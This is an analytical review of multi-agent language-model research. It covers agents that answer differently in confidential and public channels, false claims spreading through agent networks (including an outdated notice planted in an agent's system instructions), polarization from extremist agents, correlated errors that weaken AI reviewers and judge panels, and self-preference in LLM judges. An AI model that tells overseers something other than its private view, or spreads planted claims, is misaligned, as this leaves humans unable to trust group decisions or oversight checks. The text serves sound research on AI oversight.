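Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against treating the confidential responses as the model's true beliefs. Asking for a private comment may suggest that the character has something to hide, and the model can write a plausible secret for it. Still, the same agent gives different answers depending on who will read them, which matters to anyone who relies on a group's decision.

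This is harder to apply to ordinary debates about facts, because agents that solve arithmetic problems have no sponsor to repay. But the low figure of 2.8% doesn't prove that agreement in such debates is sincere, since the agents in that version hardly ever agreed and so had little agreement to fake. Asking each agent for a confidential answer after every round of a factual debate would give better evidence. If agents kept the right answers confidentially after abandoning them in public, a vote on the confidential answers should be more accurate than the public vote. If they abandoned the right answers in both, their public agreement would reflect a real change in what they answer.

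The confidential responses were also more emotional than the public messages. In a debate about the climate bill, two agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro held opposite positions throughout, both in public and in confidence. In the second round, an automatic classifier found more anger and sadness in the confidential response of the agent opposing the bill than in its public message. The supporting agent's confidential responses remained emotional in later rounds, while its public messages were more restrained.

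This is a single debate, chosen as an illustration. Neither agent could read the other's confidential responses, so the emotion in them couldn't spread directly, but both agents may have been reacting to the public argument.

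## How do errors and extreme opinions spread through larger groups of agents?

When two agents debate, each reads everything the other writes. In a larger group, an agent usually gets only some of the messages, often as a summary or a stored note, and may have no way to tell who first made a claim or whether anyone checked it. One agent's mistake can therefore become a premise for many others.

### The path of one false claim

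Suppose the analyst in the web-shop example belongs to a group of five agents and writes that the new checkout page raised weekly orders by 12%. An editor puts the figure into a summary. A planner reads the summary and works out how much stock to buy "given the 12% rise", which turns the finding into a premise that no later agent questions. The program running the group saves a line about the successful redesign to memory. A month later, a budgeting agent finds the stock plan and the saved line and treats them as two sources that agree.

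Both claims trace back to the same sentence, so the budgeting agent counts one piece of evidence twice. It can't detect this without a record of where each claim came from. Debating copies of a model make the same mistake with each other's answers.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, define the stages of this process. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion depends on it. The planner has therefore adopted the 12% figure even if the stock plan never mentions it, while an agent that quotes the figure to reject it has not. Coverage is the average probability that an agent has adopted the claim. In a single run, this is the share of agents that have adopted it. The group reaches false consensus when coverage rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

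### Five agents and a threshold

Xie and colleagues model the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, then in the next round it becomes

(1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × (1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ)).

Here β is the chance that one adopter's message passes the claim on, δ is the chance that an adopter drops it, and Π is the product of the bracketed terms for every agent j whose messages agent i reads.

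For groups in which everyone reads everyone, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If only the analyst in such a group of five agents starts with the claim, then after one round the analyst still holds it with a probability of 0.975 (1 − δ), and each of the other four has adopted it with a probability of 0.37 (β). Expected coverage is therefore (0.975 + 4 × 0.37) ÷ 5, or 49%.

| Round | Coverage |
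|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 96% |

If false consensus means coverage above 50% for three rounds in a row, the group reaches it in round 4. Coverage then settles at about 97%.

A claim can remain widespread even when agents often correct themselves. If each adopter had a 30% chance of dropping the claim in every round, coverage would still settle at about 70%, because an agent that drops the claim keeps reading four others that may repeat it. The model probably exaggerates this problem, since it lets an agent that has dropped a claim pick it up again as easily as before. An editor that had found the public holiday in the order database would still have that result in its context, so it would probably be less likely to adopt the claim again.

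### Why the network's shape matters

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a small error to grow at first:

β × ρ > δ.

The number ρ (the spectral radius of the network) measures how strongly the connections feed a claim back into the group. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other, and 2 for a manager and four workers who exchange messages only with the manager. Each round multiplies a small error by 1 − δ + β × ρ, which is the group's equivalent of the loop gain. With invented values of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, changing only who reads whom lowers this factor from 1.1 in the fully connected group, where the error grows, to 0.9 in the managed group, where it shrinks.

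A factor above 1 doesn't guarantee false consensus. In the fully connected group with those values, coverage would level off at about 22%. The condition also fails to predict spread in one-way chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. ρ is 0 in such a chain because nothing feeds back, but a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. The chains that Xie and colleagues measured ended with 92% coverage.

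They tested six popular frameworks for connecting agents, including AutoGen, CAMEL and MetaGPT. They gave the agent that starts the work a plausible but outdated notice about migrating a data source. In five of the six, every agent adopted the notice, even in some groups with a reviewer.

The researchers got that result by putting the notice into the first agent's system-level instructions, which an agent is supposed to trust, so it is less alarming than it sounds. When they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it usually reached the final output in no more than 12% of runs, although one combination of framework and task reached 46.7%. How far an error spreads evidently depends a great deal on whether it appears to come from an authoritative source.

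How far an error spreads also depends on which agent adopts it first. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks with a central manager, an error planted in the manager reached all agents. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because a manager that ignores a worker's claim keeps it from the other agents.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as later work builds on them. Their evidence is that a correction at step 2 followed an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated text, while a correction at step 6 followed 3.9. But a later correction will nearly always follow more contaminated text. To show that errors become harder to reverse, they would have to compare how often early and late corrections succeed.

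### How often later agents repair an error

Errors that models make by themselves often shrink as other agents work on the text. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version. A program split every answer into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning plausible but unsupported statements. The score combines distance from a list of reference facts with a language model's judgement, so it isn't the percentage of false claims.

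The average score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in the two-agent chains, and from 0.42 to 0.35 to 0.27 in the three-agent chains. The researchers also matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next answer.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened, so closer to the facts | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
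| Error amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed into something else | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The second agent corrected three to four claims for every one it amplified, and the third corrected about seven. Amplification was uncommon and became rarer further down the chain.

Some of this improvement comes from the choice of models. The averages imply that GPT-5.3, which had the highest hallucination score, always went first in these chains and Llama 3 70B went third. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of their three models. Chains ending with Llama scored 0.26–0.27, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33–0.34. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it answered first, so it hallucinated less when it could work from other models' text, but the improvement was smaller than the headline result suggests.

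Lower hallucination scores also didn't mean more accurate answers. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, and a single agent scored 0.792. A cautious rewrite can remove true details along with doubtful ones, which leaves less for the scoring program to flag. A single model with access to retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain, at roughly 0.80–0.82, but had a higher hallucination score. The design also included planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper gives no separate results for them.

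The contrast with the outdated notice may come from what the agents could know. A model can use its training to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but no model has learned where a particular company stores its data, or that a public holiday fell in the week when the web shop had 1,000 orders. Only an outside check, or a later agent that notices a contradiction, can catch errors like those. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* were also supposed to improve an answer, while agents in a workflow mostly use earlier results for a different task.

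### Does discussion make a group more extreme?

Opinions can spread like factual claims, and psychologists have long known that discussion can make people's opinions more extreme. In group polarization, the average opinion moves further in the direction the group already favoured. This differs from convergence to the middle, where members' opinions move closer together but the average stays the same.

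Four agents might start with opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3, an average of 1.5. If they all settle on 1.5, they have compromised. If they all settle on 2.5, the group has polarized. If they all settle on −1, something has persuaded them to abandon their original leaning. The agents agree completely in all three cases, so only their average opinion distinguishes the outcomes.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, modelling it on a classic study of people by Moscovici and Zavalloni. Four simulated participants with those starting opinions discussed a question until they agreed, then rated it again individually. Across 24 runs, the average moved by −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56, which is indistinguishable from no movement. In 21 runs the final average was between 1 and 2, which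 fits compromise.

Liu and colleagues then tested five sentences, adding one at a time to every participant's profile. When the sentence said that the participant would rather speak their mind than land in the middle, discussions became two and a half times as long, but the ratings stayed near the middle. When it said that the participant didn't want to hold up the group, the average rating fell by a further 0.23 points. None of the other sentences had a clear effect on the average. The requirement to agree can't by itself explain the lack of polarization, because the human participants had to reach agreement too.

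But all the groups started on the same side of the scale. If a model's default opinion on the question was lower than 1.5, a pull towards that default could have hidden polarization. Testing mirror-image groups, with opinions of 0, −1, −2 and −3, would distinguish the two effects. Polarization would move both kinds of group away from zero, while a default opinion would draw both towards the same point.

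Groups can also judge differently from single models even when no agent is assigned an opinion. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed each case for six rounds. A higher rating meant that causing harm for the greater good was more acceptable. Groups found harm more acceptable in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to save five, with the odds of a higher rating rising by a factor of about 1.8 (e^0.594). Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result.

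All six models shifted, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Human groups show a similar shift, which the researchers attribute to greater attention to consequences. They attribute the shift in some models to greater impartiality instead, but the evidence for this is confusing because they report an overall increase in impartiality while the separate estimates for five of the six models are negative.

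This shift counts as group polarization only if the models already approved of the harm when they were alone, so that the group moved further in that direction. If they disapproved, the same shift took the group towards the middle. Keshmirian and colleagues compared groups with single models and didn't test whether the groups moved further in the direction they initially leaned. The groups also had six rounds to reconsider. Letting a single model revise its rating six times would show how much of the change came from talking to others.

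### One extremist or ten

A few agents that never change their minds might move a whole group. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed one, five or ten extremists in a network of 104 agents, each connected to about six others. The researchers prompted the extremists to hold opinions at one end of a seven-point scale and never change them. The ordinary agents had varied personas and kept a diary of their beliefs.

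In an election scenario with five extremists, the average opinion moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average moved 2.53 points in the first round but then fell back, even though the extremists kept repeating their views, and ended only 0.90 points above where it started.

On several questions the agents ended up on the opposite side from where they started, so this isn't explained by group polarization either, which strengthens a group's initial leaning. For example, their average willingness to share unverified claims of election fraud started at 1.8 out of 7 and, with DeepSeek, ended at about 5.6.

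It is also doubtful that the extremists caused the whole shift. In a financial-crisis scenario, the shift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with either five or ten. A single agent could in principle start a cascade that reaches everyone, but a description of a collapsing banking system could also alarm the agents without any extremist. Chen and colleagues measured the shift from a survey taken before the agents interacted, and had no comparison group that went through the same crisis and conversations without extremists.

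The study did include a group without extremists when the agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. With GPT-5.5, cooperation was 95.4% without extremists and 83.0% with agents that always betrayed. Part of the drop is the extremists' own refusal to cooperate. If there were five extremists, the study's usual number, the ordinary agents cooperated about 87% of the time (83.0 × 104 ÷ 99). If the ordinary agents had stopped cooperating only with the extremists, who made up about 5% of their opponents, the figure would have been about 91%. The remaining difference suggests that some ordinary agents also became warier of each other, which is better evidence of spreading influence than the opinion scenarios provide.

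Another simulation by Liu and colleagues shows how easily an experimenter can mistake an effect of the prompt for contagion. Sixteen agents contributed credits to shared projects in changing groups of four. Before joining a new group, each agent saw what its previous group had given. Adding the sentence "You tend to do what the people around you were doing" raised the average contribution from 5.9 credits to 7.7. But contributions were already higher in the first period, before any agent had seen what others gave, so imitation can't have produced that early increase.

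Scripted simulations like these can show that a particular set-up is enough to produce an effect in the models tested, but not how often that effect occurs in working systems, where agents have tasks and tools and no experimenter has required one of them never to change its position. The experiments on moral dilemmas and on chains of answers come closer to ordinary use, because the models gave their own judgements and made their own mistakes.

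An agent in a working system can still behave much like a scripted extremist. If its system prompt contains an outdated fact, like the notice about the data source, it may keep returning to that fact whatever the other agents write.

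## Can one model catch another's mistakes if both make the same ones?

Developers often add a reviewing agent to keep other agents from building on one agent's mistake. This helps only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistake. Most pairs of models that researchers have compared have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same items more often than independent models of equal accuracy would.

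### A reviewer as good as the author

Suppose that an author and a reviewer answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and that each is right on 80. The author makes 20 mistakes. If the reviewer's errors have nothing to do with the author's, it is wrong about 20% of those 20 questions, as it is about any others, and can catch the other 16. More generally, if both have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation r, the reviewer is wrong about a share

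e + r × (1 − e)

of the author's mistakes. With e = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this comes to 60%. The reviewer can then catch at most 8 of the 20 mistakes, or 40% instead of 80%.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the author wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

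When the correlated pair agrees, its answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong as when the uncorrelated pair agrees. The correlated pair still looks like the better team, because it agrees on 84 questions instead of 68 and its reviewer raises half as many false alarms.

The 40% is an upper limit because a reviewer that can answer the question correctly may still overlook the mistake. On questions with more than two possible answers, the reviewer could do somewhat better, because a reviewer that makes a different mistake still disagrees with the author's answer.

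Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. If every pair of reviewers has the same correlation r, the average of n reviewers' errors varies as much as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Survey statisticians use this formula for samples in which people resemble each other, such as members of the same household. Five reviewers with r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent reviewers, and a hundred count as 1.98. However many there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

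### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. The study used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a website for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard.

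When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

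A shared developer made identical mistakes 6.6 percentage points more likely on HuggingFace and 2.2 points more likely on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Using a regression that allowed for these factors, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share a wrong answer about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13 to 14 points more often on HELM.

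It isn't always obvious which models are related. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. A developer who picks a reviewer from another company could still end up with a near copy of the model being reviewed.

### Why a judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones

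Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A graded model then gets credit whenever it agrees with the judge, so its score differs from its true accuracy by

(share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer) − (share on which only the judge is wrong).

Suppose a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and it is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, including 5 that the judge gets wrong, and it repeats 9 of the judge's mistakes. Its score is 60 − 5 + 9 = 64. A stronger model is right on 90, including 15 that the judge gets wrong, and it repeats 3 of the judge's mistakes. Its score is 90 − 15 + 3 = 78. The real gap of 30 points shrinks to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with every judge whose results they show, and the judges often overrated models from their own company the most.

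Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias when judges graded written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (41% correct, compared with 51% for Llama).

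To study this across 9 judges and 39 models, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

To calculate observed agreement, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages these sums over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the real pair would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 3, or about 65%. If the models actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is about 0.42.

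All nine judges in Goel and colleagues' study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the graded model's accuracy. This may be partly because judges miss mistakes they would have made themselves. They may also prefer a familiar style, as judges can when choosing between two equally good answers.

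### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

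More recent models fit this pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models on the same 400 items.

The stronger models are still safer to rely on. They were wrong about 8% of the time, so by the formula for the author and reviewer, one would miss 60% of another's mistakes, leaving undetected errors on about 5% of items. The small models were wrong about 34% of the time. One would miss only 47% of another's mistakes, but undetected errors would remain on 16% of items.

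Some of the correlation between strong models may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that chooses correctly appears to make the same error. For example, if three judges each err independently on 5% of items, and 3% of the test's labels are wrong, each judge would appear to err on about 8% of items, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this for their small open models, which make so many real errors that a few false ones have little effect on the correlation.

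*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. If two forecasters always answered 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Researchers have applied the formula for the effective number to several panels. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured copies of the same model that answered forecasting questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

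| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model, forecasting | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges in Kohli's study | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each, in Hossain and colleagues' study | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%), and the best judge beat the panel on two other sets of sentences. Neither changing the prompt nor choosing judges from different companies made much difference. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

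Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks. The comparison favours people, because the majority opinion of 100 human annotators defines the right answer. If the models apply the label "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators do, they will all seem to make the same mistake. But on a different test with fixed answers, the nine judges were still worth only 2.0 independent votes.

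A panel with a higher effective number of judges isn't always more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models, but the three reached the right verdict more often (93.3% versus 91.5%). The formula measures how much the average error varies, which is a weak guide to how often the majority is right.

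The average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46. A standard statistical model based on that average predicts that all 15 will be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%. That is only 16 questions out of 480, so a few wrong entries in the answer key could account for much of the excess.

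Ignoring correlation can lead researchers to report differences that aren't there. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether the judges significantly favoured one side. For one category of questions, the result was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes from ten judges as independent, but in 52% when they treated each comparison as a single observation.

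### Reviewing code and scientific papers

Reviewers also have to find errors in longer work, where two models may notice different ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment in which models looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A new session of the same model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 57%. Two new sessions of Claude together found 43%.

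If Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had been independent, the two models would have found about 96 errors together. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, so adding GPT-5.4 helped, but the misses overlapped more than chance would predict. GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was the better reviewer, since one review by each model did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The measurements are also rough, because a program matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews were in English.

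*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a review improves the final program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each draft and submitted a final version, without running any code. Hidden tests checked whether the programs worked.

| Author | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final versions that passed | Failures fixed | Working drafts broken |
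|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

A different model was not always a better reviewer than a copy of the author. GPT-5.5 made Claude's work worse, much as a weaker judge marks a stronger model's right answers wrong. Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts a great deal, but the revised drafts were no better than Claude's own first drafts.

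*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones different AI reviewers caught. The correlations between reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so by the formula, two of them are equivalent to 1.3 to 1.7 independent reviewers. They agreed more on which papers were difficult than on individual errors, so some pairs complement each other well.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that human reviewers had made, and three together raised 46.3%. Three independent reviewers, each with the same coverage, would have raised about 61%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human had made.

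*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reviewers' biases partly cancel out, while AI reviewers tend to share theirs. The partial overlap in the astrophysics study suggests that this sharing is a matter of degree. The problem is probably most serious when a journal uses the same model for every paper.

### When checking is easier than answering

The arithmetic so far is often too pessimistic because it assumes that a reviewer catches a mistake only if the reviewer could have given the right answer itself. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but a model that failed to find them (83 and 97) could still reject a wrong pair by multiplying the two numbers.

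GPT-5.5 may be able to catch mistakes in its own code. When it reviewed its 33 failed drafts, it repaired 21 (64%), without running tests during either writing or review. But it might also have succeeded by trying again without seeing its draft, which Xiang and colleagues didn't test. Some fixes were also trivial. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the program from running. Claude's failures were harder to repair, and each reviewer fixed 3 out of 10.

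A test that runs the code can catch errors that both models miss, because the result doesn't depend on either model's judgment. In this experiment, the hidden tests caught all 13 cases in which GPT-5.5 had broken a working draft. A proof that a computer can check step by step gives similar protection in mathematics.

Still, somebody has to decide what to test or prove. If a shop offers a discount on orders over $100 and a model reads this as "$100 or more", it may make the same mistake in both the program and its test. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem means what its author intended.

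### Errors from training and errors from the conversation

Models bring some errors to a conversation, such as misconceptions from their training, and develop others during it. If the web-shop analyst misunderstands how to test for statistical significance, a copy reviewing its work probably does too. But the claim that a checkout page overturns the theory of consumer behaviour came from mutual praise during the conversation, so a copy that read only the final note would have a good chance of objecting.

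The models answered separately in the measurements by Kim, Kohli and Hossain and their colleagues, so those correlations arose without any conversation. Conversation can raise them further. Suppose that the reviewer in the opening example, with a correlation of 0.5, reads the author's reasoning and adopts the author's answer in half of their disagreements. It now catches 4 of the author's 20 mistakes instead of 8. It also raises 4 false alarms instead of 8, so it is still right on 80 questions out of 100. The correlation has risen to 0.75, but a test of the reviewer's accuracy wouldn't reveal the change.

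Reviewing work in a new session removes the influence of the conversation but not the model's own misconceptions. Song found that Claude scored about the same whether it reviewed the work in the original session or a new one. However, the errors had been planted in separate sessions, not produced by the original conversation, so a new session had little influence to remove.

To find out where a mistake came from, a developer can put the original question to several new copies of the model. If they make the mistake as often as the agents did, it probably comes from the model itself, and another copy is unlikely to catch it. If they usually get the answer right, the conversation probably caused the mistake, and even another copy of the same model could catch it by working from the original data without reading the discussion.

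## Do models favour their own work and that of related models?

A reviewer that could spot a mistake may still overlook it because it favours the author. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models, such as a smaller model from the same developer. A judge that usually picks its own answers is not necessarily showing self-preference, since those answers may be better.

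### From ten points to three

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own and one by a rival, and picks its own 60 times. If both writers were equally good, a fair judge would pick each about 50 times, so the raw preference is 10 points. Human readers who don't know who wrote each answer prefer the judge's answers in 57 of the pairs. Better answers therefore account for 7 of the 10 points, and only 3 can be self-preference.

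Those 3 points are a net figure. For example, the judge might have picked its own answer in 10 of the 43 pairs where the rival's was better, and the rival's in 7 of the 57 pairs where its own was better. It would then have made 17 mistakes, with a net difference of 3 in its own favour.

Even a positive net figure doesn't prove favouritism. Suppose a very weak model wrote the better answer in only 10 of the 100 pairs and guesses when it judges. It will pick its own answer about 50 times, 40 more than it should, but it would pick any other weak writer's answers just as often.

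### Adjusting for human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers for qualities such as helpfulness and faithfulness to a source text. Three trained people also scored each answer, and their average served as the measure of quality. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family.

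Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. The number β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people score the judge's answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.4. Each judge has its own leniency term, so a judge that gives every answer high marks doesn't appear biased towards itself.

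GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The self-preference was small, roughly 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so it could change which of two strong models ranks higher.

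The method depends on the human scores being an accurate measure of quality. If they are imprecise, the formula removes only part of a strong model's advantage and counts the rest as self-preference. That error would make strong models appear to favour their own work and weak ones appear to underrate theirs, which is roughly the pattern here, although GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit it. The results stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other model families.

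### Comparing with reference judges

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the subtraction from the opening example, but replaced the human readers with a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. When Qwen2.5 72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. The reference judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's bias towards itself was −2.2 points, even though it picked its own answers more than half the time.

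A difference that small is hard to interpret. In a check on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the reference judges agreed with people on 74 pairs, and the win rates based on the judges' choices differed by 3 points from those based on people's choices.

Small models showed much larger biases. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a bias of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a small model that guessed which answer was better would also get a high bias score, because its own answers rarely deserve to win.

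Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this, partly with Chen and colleagues' data. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. They measured self-preference as the judge's probability of voting for its own worse answer minus its probability of voting for the replacement. The table gives results for AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

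| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

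The smallest Qwen model voted for worse answers about as often as expected by chance, regardless of who had written them. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to favour their own answer. On this measure, self-preference rises with model size.

Some of that rise may still reflect the quality of the answers. Roytburg and colleagues matched answers only by whether they were the worse of the two. A large model's losing answer is probably closer in quality to the winner than a small model's is, so a judge could reasonably vote for it more often.

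Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments from four earlier papers in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or a negative one, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had several judges compare the same answers, so they needed no separate measure of quality. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each of four families of open models compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own text, so the experiment measured only preference for a model's own family.

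To calculate Qwen's bias, Awuni and colleagues took the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers and subtracted the other judges' average support for those answers. The more obvious method would subtract the Qwen judge's average support for the other families' answers. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family wins, with half a win if the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed.

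| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Family preference | Result of the obvious calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
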